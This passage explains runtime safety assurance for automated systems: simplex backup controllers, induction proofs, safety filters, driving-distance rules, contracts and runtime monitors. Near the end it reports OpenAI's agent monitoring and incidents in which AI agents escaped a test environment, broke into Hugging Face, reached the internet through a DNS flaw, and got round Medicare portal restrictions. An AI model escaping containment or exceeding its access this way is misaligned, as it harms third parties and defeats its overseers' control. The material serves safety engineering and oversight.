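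Auto GCAS keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take if the recovery began now. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain, plus a safety margin, and starts the recovery when the two are about to meet. The F-16 version uses only one recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull at five times the force of gravity. Engineers could verify it in advance, and pilots know what to expect because it resembles the recovery they learn to fly themselves.

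It is designed to act very late. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From their reactions, the developers concluded that a recovery would not bother an alert pilot if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the Arizona dive, the aircraft lost more than 900 feet a second on average, or more than 1,350 feet every 1.5 seconds.

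The developers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that putting collision prevention last was critical to pilots' acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. Auto GCAS therefore has an off switch and a setting with smaller margins for low flying. It also doesn't intervene during landing or mid-air refuelling, if the aircraft is too slow to recover, or if a subsystem it needs has failed. In those situations, the pilot has no automatic backup. Reviewers of a simplex design should ask for the list of conditions that disable it.

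Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. An expert at AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, says the system has "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" on the F-16 versions that carry it. The saves are strong evidence that the recovery works, but they do not give a failure rate, which would also require knowing how often the system should have acted and didn't. The US Navy will begin installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

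A crash in Taiwan shows how a backup can share a weakness with the system it protects. On 6 January 2026, an upgraded F-16 disappeared off the east coast at night. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reports that the pilot had said a mission computer fault kept him from seeing his flight path or altitude. The aircraft did not have the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), and the loss led to calls for faster installation. But a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews (*F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？*, 2026) that Auto GCAS takes its data from the same mission computer and could not have worked if the computer had failed.

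Auto GCAS also does not prevent mid-air collisions, which account for about 24 percent of F-16 losses. The ground stays in place and can be mapped, but another aircraft's path depends on its pilot. An extended system designed to prevent both ground and mid-air collisions passed its flight tests in 2017. AFRL later reported that it still could not enter service because the aircraft had no suitable fast, encrypted data link to share their positions.

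### Systems that have no harmless stop

Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on course to clear the terrain, while it is still flying at several hundred miles an hour. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup plan has to end in a safe movement, such as flying in circles away from obstacles. Circling is safe only while the aircraft has enough fuel left to reach a runway. If it has fuel for 45 minutes and the nearest runway is 30 minutes away, it can circle for at most 15 minutes. An aircraft is permanently safe only on the ground, so the backup plan also has to include flying to a runway and landing.

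A spacecraft can sometimes do better. Hobbs and colleagues simulate a 50 kg spacecraft that must stay at least half a kilometre from another one and whose thrusters take 100 seconds to slow it by 1 m/s. If it reaches the right combination of position and speed, it will travel round the other craft on an ellipse every 102 minutes with its engines off. In their model, this is safe for ever. In reality, a small push could move it off the ellipse, so they recommend a controller that steers it back, which takes fuel. The decision module must therefore count fuel as part of the spacecraft's state and stop the advanced controller from using up what the backup will need.

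An electricity grid has to match supply to demand every second. If its controller stopped and left every power station at its last setting, the settings would soon be wrong, and shutting down the grid would cut off hospitals. The backup therefore has to be a simple controller that keeps running the grid, with enough reserve power to last until people can take over. Suppose demand can rise by at most 20 MW a minute and the control room needs 20 minutes to bring in more supply (the figures are invented). The backup then needs 400 MW in reserve when it takes over. An AI system might save money by running with less, and this would cause no problem until someone had to switch it off. Even with the full reserve, the proof covers only 20 minutes, after which safety depends on the control-room staff.

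The state of the work when a system stops can matter as much as the time left for someone to take over. Suppose a surgical robot has clamped an artery and is sewing it up. Again using invented figures, the clamp must come off within 20 minutes, sewing takes 12, and a surgeon needs 5 minutes to take over. If the surgeon can continue from the robot's stitches, the repair will be finished 17 minutes after clamping, whenever the robot fails. If the surgeon has to undo the stitches and start again, the repair is certain to be finished in time only if the robot fails in the first 3 minutes. For the next 9 minutes, neither stopping nor handing over is provably safe.

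A shorter guarantee period would not help this patient. If the guarantee ends in the sixth minute, the artery is still half sewn, and refusing to renew it would be as dangerous as letting the robot continue. The hospital could have a surgeon ready at the table and teach the robot to make stitches that a person can continue. Otherwise, before the robot closes the clamp, the hospital needs a proof that covers the whole repair.

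## Joining short guarantees into a long deployment

Unlike the surgical robot, the warehouse cart can safely stop within a second at any time, so its proof can cover a much shorter period than its shift. Each check by the cart's decision module covers only the next 1.1 seconds, by which time the cart can be standing still, but together the checks protect people for eight hours. A proof by induction joins the checks by showing that a condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it.

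### The induction proof

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) gives the proof for the design in which a decision module checks and stores backup plans. It calls a plan permanently safe if the system breaks no safety rule while carrying out the plan's commands in order and then repeating the last one forever, under any disturbances the world model allows. For a cart at full speed, such a plan could be ten braking commands followed by "keep the brakes on".

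The theorem has two conditions. A permanently safe plan must be in storage at the start, and the decision module must never accept a plan that is not permanently safe. The proof then goes as follows:

1. At the start, the stored plan is permanently safe by assumption.
2. Suppose the stored plan is permanently safe at some later step, and the controllers propose a new one. If the decision module accepts the new plan, that plan is permanently safe, because the module accepts no others. If it rejects the new plan, the old one stays in storage.
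3. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan. The next state breaks no safety rule, and the rest of the plan is permanently safe from there, because the definition already allowed for every disturbance. If the plan has only one command left, the system keeps that command and repeats it.
4. The stored plan is therefore permanently safe at the next step too, and so at every step after that.

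The cart starts its shift standing still, with the stored plan "keep the brakes on". An eight-hour shift contains 288,000 decisions, but the proof doesn't depend on the number of decisions, so it would work equally well for a year.

The world model must be right at every one of those decisions. Suppose the cart has just accepted another step at full speed with 2.85 m of clear space, and the nearest person starts running towards it at 5 m/s. After 0.1 seconds the gap is 2.15 m, but the stored braking plan needs 2.5 m. The plan is no longer safe, even if the runner slows to a walk, and the induction cannot continue until the cart is standing still again. The chance of at least one such failure grows over the shift, as calculated earlier.

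A system that keeps moving needs a separate argument for what happens after its plan ends. In the case study with robots, each plan ended with zero acceleration, and the decision module checked that the straight lines ahead of the robots did not cross. This check is not quite enough, because the robots had to stay 1.7 units apart and two lines can come closer than that without crossing. For the simulated F-16s, the module required every aircraft to be banked by less than 15 degrees and all the distances between them to have been growing for several seconds. Two aircraft moving apart in straight lines at constant speed will never come closer again, but an aircraft banked at 10 degrees is still turning. A reviewer should look closely at the end of the plan, because the claim about all future time depends on it.

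### The handover condition

Black-box simplex in effect renews the cart's guarantee ten times a second. An operator who renews every two hours likewise needs every state in which one period can end to be a permitted starting state for the next. This is the handover condition, *E* ⊆ *X*<sub>0</sub>, where *E* is the set of possible end states and *X*<sub>0</sub> is the next period's set of permitted starting states.

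The heated house shows how a chain of short guarantees can fail. In two hours the house can lose up to 3 °C or gain up to 6 °C, whatever the AI system does. A proof that the house will stay between 8 °C and 30 °C for two hours therefore works only if the house starts between 11 °C and 24 °C.

| Period | Permitted at the start | Possible at the start | Possible at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon to 2 pm | 11 to 24 °C | 14 °C | 11 to 20 °C |
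| 2 pm to 4 pm | 11 to 24 °C | 11 to 20 °C | 8 to 26 °C |
| 4 pm to 6 pm | 11 to 24 °C | 8 to 26 °C | no proof |

The first two guarantees are true and they join up, but the second can end outside the range in which the third may start. The chain therefore reaches four o'clock, no further than a single four-hour proof. If the house happens to be at 15 °C then, the verifier can approve another two hours, but if it is at 8.1 °C with cold radiators, the verifier must refuse, and the thermostat may no longer be able to keep the pipes from freezing.

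Including the thermostat in every period's proof solves this. The thermostat takes over whenever the house is below 8.5 °C at a decision, and it can keep the house safe from a starting temperature of 8.25 °C. Leaving aside overheating, which needs a similar rule, the permitted range now starts at 8.25 °C instead of 11 °C, and every period must end in a state the thermostat can handle.

The description of that state has to include more than the temperature. A house at 8.1 °C is safe if the radiators are already hot and the thermostat stays in control, but not if the radiators are cold. If the verifier receives only a thermometer reading at the handover, it has to assume the radiators are cold and refuse to certify the house as safe.

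### Recursive feasibility and predictive safety filters

Model-predictive control, the method behind the robots' backup plans, also joins short plans together. The controller carries out only the first command of each plan, then plans again. Without a handover condition, it can reach a state from which it has no safe plan. For example, a car's controller might find a 20-step plan that hits nothing, carry out one step, and then find that every new 20-step plan hits a wall that was just beyond the range of the first plan.

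Engineers call a scheme recursively feasible if having a valid plan at one step ensures that there will be a valid plan at the next. The usual method is to make every plan end in a terminal set, where some simple controller can keep the system forever. One step later, the controller can drop the first command from the old plan and add one command from the simple controller to the end. This produces a valid plan, though it may not be the best one.

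*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) uses a version of this idea to protect a system while a controller learns by trial and error. Its predictive safety filter searches for an *N*-step plan that stays within all the limits, ends in the terminal set and has a first command as close as possible to the one the learning controller proposes. If the proposed command can start such a plan, the filter lets it through unchanged.

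If an *N*-step plan existed at the previous step but none exists now, the filter searches for one with *N* − 1 steps. It can always use the rest of the previous plan. The filter can keep shortening the plan until the system reaches the terminal set, where a known controller takes over. The shortening is necessary because Wabersich and Zeilinger allow a more general terminal set, from which the known controller must keep the system within its limits but may let it leave the set.

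With an inexact model, the system will not end up exactly where the plan predicts. The filter therefore narrows the limits for later steps, which leaves room for corrections. By step *i* it has narrowed them by the fraction

ε(1 − ρ<sup>*i*/2</sup>) / (1 − ρ<sup>1/2</sup>)

Here ε is the margin at the first step (not the error probability used earlier), and ρ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when deviations are slower to correct. Wabersich and Zeilinger's test used ε = 0.02, ρ = 0.99 and plans of 20 steps, so the margins used up 38 percent of the permitted range by the end of the plan. With the same ε and ρ, the margins would use up the whole range by step 58, so a 60-step plan could not exist. Short plans that the filter renews at every step can therefore support a guarantee even when no long plan exists.

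Under the theorem, if the model's error is small enough and a first plan exists, the system has at least a chosen probability of staying within its limits at all future steps. One probability can cover the whole deployment because the uncertainty concerns fixed properties of the system, like the brakes that may have been weak since delivery. The theorem does not give a figure for how small the error must be, and Wabersich and Zeilinger set the margins in their test by running simulations.

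In the test, a controller had to learn to swing a simulated pendulum upright without letting it go more than 5 degrees past the top. Each backup plan had to bring the pendulum back to within 30 degrees of hanging straight down. The controller succeeded after eight attempts, or 30 seconds in total, and never broke the limits, although it did when tested without the filter.

In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that small deviations from the model's assumptions can make the filter fail. They add a second planning problem that always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works. This second problem treats the limits as soft, so the system may exceed them on the way back. The method can restart the induction after a break, but it does not undo any harm done in the meantime.

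### Safe distances between cars

On a road, the handover condition has to allow for other drivers. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the company Mobileye, proposes a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) that uses safe distances for this. A car must stay far enough from the vehicles ahead and beside it, and it must respond, for example by braking, when a distance is about to become too short.

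Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, use a similar rule. If the car in front can brake at least as hard as the one behind, the safe distance is

*d* = *v*δ + *v*²/(2*a*) − *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*a*<sub>f</sub>)

where *v* is the rear car's speed, δ its reaction time and *a* its braking, and *v*<sub>f</sub> and *a*<sub>f</sub> are the speed and braking of the car in front. Suppose both drive at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), the rear car reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at up to 5 m/s². The rear car must then stay 9 m behind. If it does so at one decision, it can brake in time whatever the front car does before the next one.

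*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof, checked by the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that cars following the RSS rules do not collide. The proof covers movement along the lane but not sideways. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), RSS would lead to zero accidents if all cars followed it. Pek and Althoff object that RSS cannot give strong guarantees because it relies on common-sense rules that other people may not follow. Their own method has the same problem, but its assumption about other road users is much more explicit.

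### Fail-safe trajectories in city traffic

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, apply the induction to city driving. They guarantee "legal safety", which means that the automated car never causes an accident, even though other road users may do anything that traffic rules allow. Pek and Althoff explain how this works in each planning cycle:

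1. The car's usual planner proposes an intended trajectory based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. A prediction tool computes every place that each road user could legally occupy at each moment.
3. The verifier finds the last moment on the intended trajectory from which the car can still stay safe forever.
4. From that moment, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that avoids all the predicted places and ends in a permanently safe state, such as standing still in a suitable area.
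5. If it succeeds, the car may follow the intended trajectory up to that moment, with the fail-safe trajectory as its ending. If it fails, the car continues on the last trajectory that passed, including the fail-safe ending.

The car begins at a standstill and can stay there, which gives the induction its starting point.

The fail-safe trajectory has to be ready within a fraction of a second, and the general problem of planning a car's movement takes too long to solve. Pek and Althoff therefore split the problem into movement along the lane and movement across it, and simplify each part so that standard software can find the best solution quickly. The planner first checks whether braking alone would avoid every place other traffic is predicted to occupy. If not, it looks for a way to swerve into another lane. In city traffic, the prediction took 20 milliseconds on average, and computing a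 five-second fail-safe plan took another 16.

The 2020 study tested the method on critical situations recorded in real traffic. According to Tech Briefs, the tests ran in a virtual model built from data that an automated vehicle collected in Munich. The simulated car followed only safe trajectories, even when its planner did not account for other road users.

Pek and Althoff also carried out 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, a deliberately malicious planner made the car swerve from side to side and chose random speeds, but the car still stopped just short of a foam dummy vehicle. In another, a vehicle simulated in the car's software cut in ahead and braked hard, and the car moved onto the shoulder. Because that vehicle was simulated, the experiment tested the planning and steering but not whether the sensors would have detected a real one in time.

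They recorded four drives along a 17 km route near Munich with a human at the wheel, then checked the driver's choices to find out how often the method would intervene. In the drive with the most interventions, the verifier approved 6,056 of 6,157 attempts, or 98.4 percent. The other 101 would have taken up about 23 seconds of a typical 23-minute drive. The table shows their causes, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

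| Reason for intervening | Attempts | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | yes |
| Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | no |
| Planning software failed to find a trajectory | 14 | no |
| Vehicle left the mapped area to park | 7 | no |

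The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 percent. Passengers would probably accept that, though a driver close behind might not. Most of the unjustified interventions happened because the model of legal behaviour was too broad, and adding right-of-way rules would prevent them. But the guarantee would then also depend on other drivers obeying those rules.

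The guarantee depends partly on who is at fault, so it still holds if another driver illegally runs a red light and hits the car. Pek and Althoff note that the system can adjust its prediction when it detects an individual misbehaving, but this helps only if there is still time to react. The model also excludes some legal behaviour. Their driving tests assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s, which a running child exceeds, and that other vehicles accelerate or brake at no more than 5 m/s². Many cars can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road, and assuming that rate would raise the safe distance from 9 m to 16 m in the example of two cars at 50 km/h.

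Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), also at the Technical University of Munich, have since driven a real car using a method that repairs trajectories when they break traffic rules. For example, it makes the car stop before a stop line for the required time. They warn that frequent replanning can make a car behave inconsistently and confuse the people around it.

### Contracts between periods and components

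An assume-guarantee contract specifies what a component guarantees if certain assumptions hold. The handover condition is such a contract between periods. If a period starts in a permitted state, it is guaranteed to leave the system in a permitted starting state for the next period. Contracts can also connect components that run at the same time, as in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*.

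Its main example is a small rover that must visit a series of targets without running out of power. The rover has no map, so the only way back to a power station that it can rely on is the way it came. One component, the mission planner, chooses where to go, and another, the navigator, steers. Their contracts on energy are as follows:

- The mission planner guarantees that the battery always holds enough energy to return to the last power station. It assumes that the return uses at most 1 + ε times the energy of the outward trip, where ε allows for errors in steering and measurement.
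- The navigator guarantees this limit on the return energy. It assumes certain facts about the rover's sensors and motors, which the physical equipment must provide.

Under the proof rule, if the navigator and the equipment together guarantee the energy limit without relying on the planner, and the planner guarantees a sufficient battery given that limit, then the whole rover always has a sufficient battery. Engineers don't need to study how the navigator steers to work out when the planner must turn the rover back. It must do so when the battery has only enough energy left for one more planning step, a half-turn, the way back from that step, and the return trip.

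The navigator stays within the energy limit only under its backup controller, not its advanced one, so when the planner decides to return, the planner and navigator must switch to their backups together. If each had its own simplex system and the two did not coordinate, the planner could order a return that the navigator then made too long for the energy limit.

In a simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 units of charge out of 100 and reached the power station with 0.07. The simulation set ε to zero because it contained no errors. The return used 29 units, so a real rover that needed 1 percent more would have stopped a little short of the station. The contract can account for that extra 1 percent, but someone has to measure it and include it.

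### Circular assumptions

Contracts that depend on each other can all be true and still guarantee nothing. Suppose two warehouse carts approach a crossing that is safe only if both stay below 0.5 m/s. Each cart's supplier guarantees that its cart will stay below 0.5 m/s as long as the other cart does. Together, these contracts don't ensure that the carts will be slow. If both drive at 2 m/s, neither contract is broken, because each one's assumption is false.

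Together, "if *p* then *q*" and "if *q* then *p*" do not prove either *p* or *q*. The carts' contracts become useful if each guarantee refers to a later time than its assumption. Suppose both carts start slow, and each guarantees to be slow at the next step if the other is slow now. Then both are slow at the second step, which makes both slow at the third, and so on, by the same induction as before.

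For the same reason, the component-based design inserts a delay of one clock tick wherever two components depend on each other's outputs, and in its energy proof, only one side makes assumptions about the other. A reviewer can draw an arrow from each assumption to the guarantee that supports it. If the arrows form a loop, the supplier has to show that at least one arrow points to an earlier moment and that the conditions hold at the start.

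### Harm that adds up

A chain of periods can satisfy the handover condition and still allow too much harm in total. The usual paracetamol limits for an adult are 1 g at a time, at least four hours apart, and 4 g in any 24 hours. Suppose an AI system runs a hospital's drug dispenser under a four-hour guarantee that it gives a patient at most one 1 g dose, at the start of the period. Six periods in a row could each meet the guarantee and together give the patient 6 g in 24 hours, which is over the limit.

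| Start of period | Dose | Within the period's limit? | Total since midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 1 g | yes | 1 g |
| 4 am | 1 g | yes | 2 g |
| 8 am | 1 g | yes | 3 g |
| Noon | 1 g | yes | 4 g |
| 4 pm | 1 g | yes | 5 g |
| 8 pm | 1 g | yes | 6 g |

Every period passes its check, but the patient receives one and a half times the daily limit. The verifier cannot detect this because each period starts with no record of what the patient has already received.

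The state passed from one period to the next must include the earlier doses. The verifier can then require, as an invariant, that a new dose never bring the total for the past 24 hours above 4 g. The component-based simplex paper notes that extra variables of this kind can turn any safety property into an invariant. The dispenser must record the time and amount of each dose, because a running total alone doesn't show when each dose will be 24 hours old. The record must survive a software restart and include paracetamol from other sources, such as a cold remedy from a nurse.

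The dispenser can always stop safely by giving nothing, which adds nothing to the total. In other systems, stopping uses some of the allowance. The rover uses energy to return to the power station, so its planner has to set that energy aside before each step. The rover's running total is the energy already used plus the energy the return would take.

With the 24-hour record, the dispenser gives four doses by noon and then no more until midnight. The patient is safe from an overdose but may be in pain for much of the afternoon and evening.

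### Finishing the task

A system can stay safe through a whole chain of periods without ever doing its job. The cart that never leaves its charging point is one example, and Mehmood and colleagues point out that a decision module can cause this behavior by rejecting every new plan.

A second theorem therefore gives conditions for the advanced controller to keep full control. It must propose only commands after which a permanently safe plan still exists. The backup controller must find a permanently safe plan beginning with the proposed command whenever there is one, and the decision module must accept every such plan. These conditions are demanding, and they ensure only that nothing will overrule the advanced controller, which could still drive the cart in circles.

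Simplex cannot enforce a promise that a task will "eventually" be finished, because the system could always finish later, so there is never a moment when the promise is about to be broken. Adding a deadline creates such a moment. In the component-based design, the rover's backup controllers can visit the remaining targets within a known time. At each step, the decision module calculates the longest time they could need from anywhere the rover could be by the next step, and switches to them before that time exceeds the time left.

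Suppose the cart has ten minutes to deliver a package, and its backup route is 240 m long at 0.5 m/s, which takes eight minutes. The advanced controller can spend almost two minutes on detours before the backup has to take over. This calculation assumes nothing blocks the route. The rover's proof similarly assumes stationary obstacles, a complete map and enough battery.

The cart's safety claim holds wherever people stand and however long they stay there, so it cannot guarantee a delivery time. To promise delivery in ten minutes, the operator would need another assumption, for example that people delay the cart for at most one minute in total, which would leave about one minute for detours. It is best to put this assumption in a separate claim about delivery, so that if a long conversation in the aisle breaks it, the package arrives late but the safety guarantee still holds.

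## Checking the assumptions and renewing the guarantee

The cart's safety proof holds however long people stand in the aisle, but it relies on assumptions about how fast they move, how well the brakes work and what the scanner reports. If one of these assumptions becomes false during a shift, the mathematics is still correct but no longer describes this warehouse. The operator can't learn this from the proof and needs some other way to find out.

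### How assumptions stop being true

If brake wear reduces the cart's deceleration from 2 m/s² to 1.8 m/s², the cart will need 3.13 m of clear space, but its decision module will still accept 2.85 m.

People change their behaviour too. The more safely the cart runs, the sooner the staff are likely to feel confident enough to jog across its path.

A software update can break an assumption without changing the cart's controller. Suppose the scanner's manufacturer releases an update that smooths its readings to remove noise, so the distances it reports are now 0.2 seconds old. The cart and a walking person can approach each other at 3.5 m/s, so the person may be 0.7 m closer than the scanner reports.

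An AI system can also make its own world model inaccurate by doing its job. If the cart stacks boxes at the ends of the aisles, it creates corners that hide people from the scanner. No single delivery is dangerous, but after a few hundred, the scanner no longer reports the true distance to the nearest person.

How often the operator should check an assumption depends on how quickly it can fail.

| Assumption | Likely change | Suitable check |
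|---|---|---|
| The brakes slow the cart by at least 2 m/s² | Gradual wear | A test stop in an empty area before each shift |
| The scanner reports the true distance | A software update | A test with a dummy at a known distance after each update |
| The scanner reports the true distance | Boxes that block its view | A comparison with a map of the aisles every hour |
| Nobody moves faster than 1.5 m/s | Somebody runs | Every scan, ten times a second |

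If new brakes can slow the cart at 2.4 m/s² and lose at most 0.01 m/s² per shift, they meet the assumption for 40 shifts, and an operator can safely wait until the next renewal to test them if it comes within that time. But a person can start running in less than a second, which is too fast for any renewal schedule, so the cart also needs a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether an assumption still holds.

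### Comparing predictions with measurements

A simple monitor compares each new measurement with the range the verifier has already calculated. When the heated house is at 14 °C, the world model allows temperatures from 13.75 to 14.5 °C ten minutes later. An accurate reading of 13.6 °C would prove the model wrong, perhaps because the night is colder than −10 °C. A reading of 14.2 °C would be consistent with the model, but also with many wrong models.

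After the low reading, the monitor should hand control to the thermostat. But the proof that the thermostat can keep the house above 8 °C uses the same world model. On a night of −18 °C, the boiler may not warm the house by 1 °C an hour even at full power. The safe mode should therefore rely on fewer assumptions than normal operation. A valve that drains the pipes, for example, would protect them at any temperature.

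### False alarms and late alarms

The cart's monitor for running people could work as follows:

1. Ten times a second, it takes each person's position from the scanner and calculates their speed since the previous reading.
2. It compares this speed with a threshold of 1.5 m/s, the limit in the world model.
3. It raises the alarm after a set number of fast readings in a row, because a single one may be an error.
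4. The cart then brakes and stands still until a member of staff restarts it.

The number of readings in step 3 determines both how often the alarm is false and how late it comes. Suppose one reading in 1,000 wrongly shows somebody moving too fast, these errors are independent, and one person is always in view. Suppose also that this person starts running straight at the cart at 5 m/s just after a reading. While the cart is still driving at 2 m/s, the gap shrinks by 0.7 m every tenth of a second. After the alarm, the cart travels another metre before it stops, while the runner covers another 5 m.

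| Fast readings required | False alarms | Delay | The cart stops in time if the run starts at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 an hour | 0.1 s | 6.7 m away |
| 2 | one in 28 hours | 0.2 s | 7.4 m away |
| 3 | one in 28,000 hours | 0.3 s | 8.1 m away |

If each restart takes a minute, a monitor that reacts to a single reading keeps the cart stopped for more than a third of the time. Requiring two readings reduces the downtime to about a minute every 28 hours. A third reading would prevent most of that, but the cart would no longer stop in time for people who start running between 7.4 and 8.1 m away, so two readings is the best choice here.

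That conclusion depends on the errors being independent. If a reflective vest disrupts the scanner for half a second at a time, five readings in a row are wrong, so waiting for two or three of them hardly reduces the number of false alarms.

Even the quickest of these monitors can't protect somebody who starts running 3 m from the cart. The cart would brake at its next decision but still be moving at about 1.3 m/s when they collided. To cover this case, the operator would have to assume a higher speed for people in the world model or slow the cart down whenever people are near.

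### Monitoring AI agents at OpenAI

The same trade-off applies to OpenAI's monitoring, but the delays are minutes instead of tenths of a second. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

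IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company has also built a central control that stops a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. In a slow case, about an hour could therefore pass between the first sign of trouble and the stop.

Whether an hour is short enough depends on how fast the agent does harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors on. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The engineers knew about the incident when they built the monitors, so the replay is weaker evidence than a new case would be.

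In a new case in September, a model in training exploited an error in the settings of DNS, the internet's address system, to get online. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

### If there is a guarantee, why monitor?

Hatfield-Dodds, the critic who called formal verification overrated, thinks planning for runtime monitoring is an excellent idea. But he argues that it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee.

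Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can reply that the guarantee is conditional. The cart's proof establishes that a moving cart never touches anyone if nobody moves faster than 1.5 m/s and the other assumptions hold. The proof cannot establish that those assumptions hold, so the monitor tests them. Ammann gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned to play in a simulation that uses three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber on the bat. Nobody has proved how closely the springs match real rubber, but a monitor could detect bounces that differ from the simulation and switch to a backup controller.

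The reply is right, but developers who install a monitor are admitting that their model may not be sound, because a monitor attached to a sound over-approximation would never have anything to detect. They should say so in the claim, and Hatfield-Dodds can fairly object to anyone who advertises the guarantee without its conditions.

A monitor can still make a conditional guarantee much more useful. The (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> bound counts every error in the world model as a failure. If a monitor catches nine in ten of these errors early enough to prevent harm, the operator can use a tenth of the original ε, and the cart can run about ten times as long for the same total risk. The operator needs evidence for the nine-in-ten figure, for example from planting errors on purpose and counting how many the monitor catches in time.

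Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that anyone can build a sound and useful model of an open-ended domain such as conversation. Monitoring doesn't resolve this doubt, because a monitor checks stated limits, such as the cart's 1.5 m/s, and an open-ended domain has none.

### What a clean record supports

When a period ends without an accident, the operator has some new evidence that the system is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how long the record is compared with the next period.

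Suppose failures happen at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour, so that the chance of *t* hours without one is e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. Suppose also that every value of λ seemed equally plausible at the start, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After *t* failure-free hours, Bayes' rule gives λ the probability density *t*e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. To find the chance of surviving another *s* hours, average e<sup>−λ*s*</sup> over that density:

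∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> *t*e<sup>−λ*t*</sup> e<sup>−λ*s*</sup> dλ = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of running another 10 hours without one is 99 percent, and the chance of running another 1,000 is 50 percent.

Renewing for shorter periods doesn't improve these odds. If an operator renews for ten hours at a time, the chance of getting through the next ten hours is at least 99 percent at every renewal, and it rises slightly each time. But a hundred renewals cover 1,000 hours, and the chance of getting through all of them is still 50 percent.

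The uniform prior is pessimistic, because it considers a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as plausible as one between zero and one. An engineer who has a proof usually has reason to expect better. Suppose the proof and other checks justify 90 percent confidence, before operation starts, that the system has no fault that could cause a failure. If it does have one, assume nothing about how often it causes failures. The chance of surviving *s* more hours is then at least the lowest value, over all possible λ, of

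(0.9 + 0.1e<sup>−λ(*t*+*s*)</sup>) / (0.9 + 0.1e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>)

The table compares the two calculations after 1,000 clean hours.

| Further hours | Uniform prior | 90 percent confidence that there is no fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | at least 99.96% |
| 100 | 90.9% | at least 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 50% | at least 97.4% |
| 10,000 | 9.1% | at least 92.7% |

For the next 1,000 hours, the worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once in 1,400 hours. A fault that causes more frequent failures would probably have shown up already, and one that causes rarer failures will probably not show up soon. The proof makes any fault unlikely, and the clean record rules out most of the faults that would cause a failure soon.

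*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses this kind of reasoning to explain how regulators can certify a new airliner. A successful type may make between 100 million and a billion flights, but engineers might make only about 1,000 test flights before certification. Together with the other evidence, those test flights can justify confidence in the first six months, when only a few aircraft are in service, but not in the type's whole lifetime. The operators then "bootstrap" their way forward, using each six months without a failure to support another six with a larger fleet.

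Researchers have since adapted the idea to automated vehicles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which the developer expands a deployment in stages. The size of each stage depends on a lower bound on the chance of operating without failure over a limited future period, called the "confidence horizon". The confidence horizon acts as a guarantee period based partly on experience, and it can lengthen as more experience accumulates.

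All of these calculations assume that the future will resemble the past. If a heating system runs for 1,000 hours without a fault in autumn, that is little evidence of how it will perform in winter.

### How renewal can go wrong

A record may look clean because nobody has found the harm yet. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got around the restrictions on Australia's Medicare statistics portal and opened public and non-public files, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's personal information, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The incident gives a realistic figure for how long such harm can go unnoticed, though it is not a failed proof, because no formal guarantee covered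 the agent.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline from official documents. The breach happened between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June UTC). Someone at OpenAI had noted it by 12 August, 55 days later. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, and the agency saw the email the next day. Albanese complained that OpenAI had sent the email to a public mailbox and had taken far too long.

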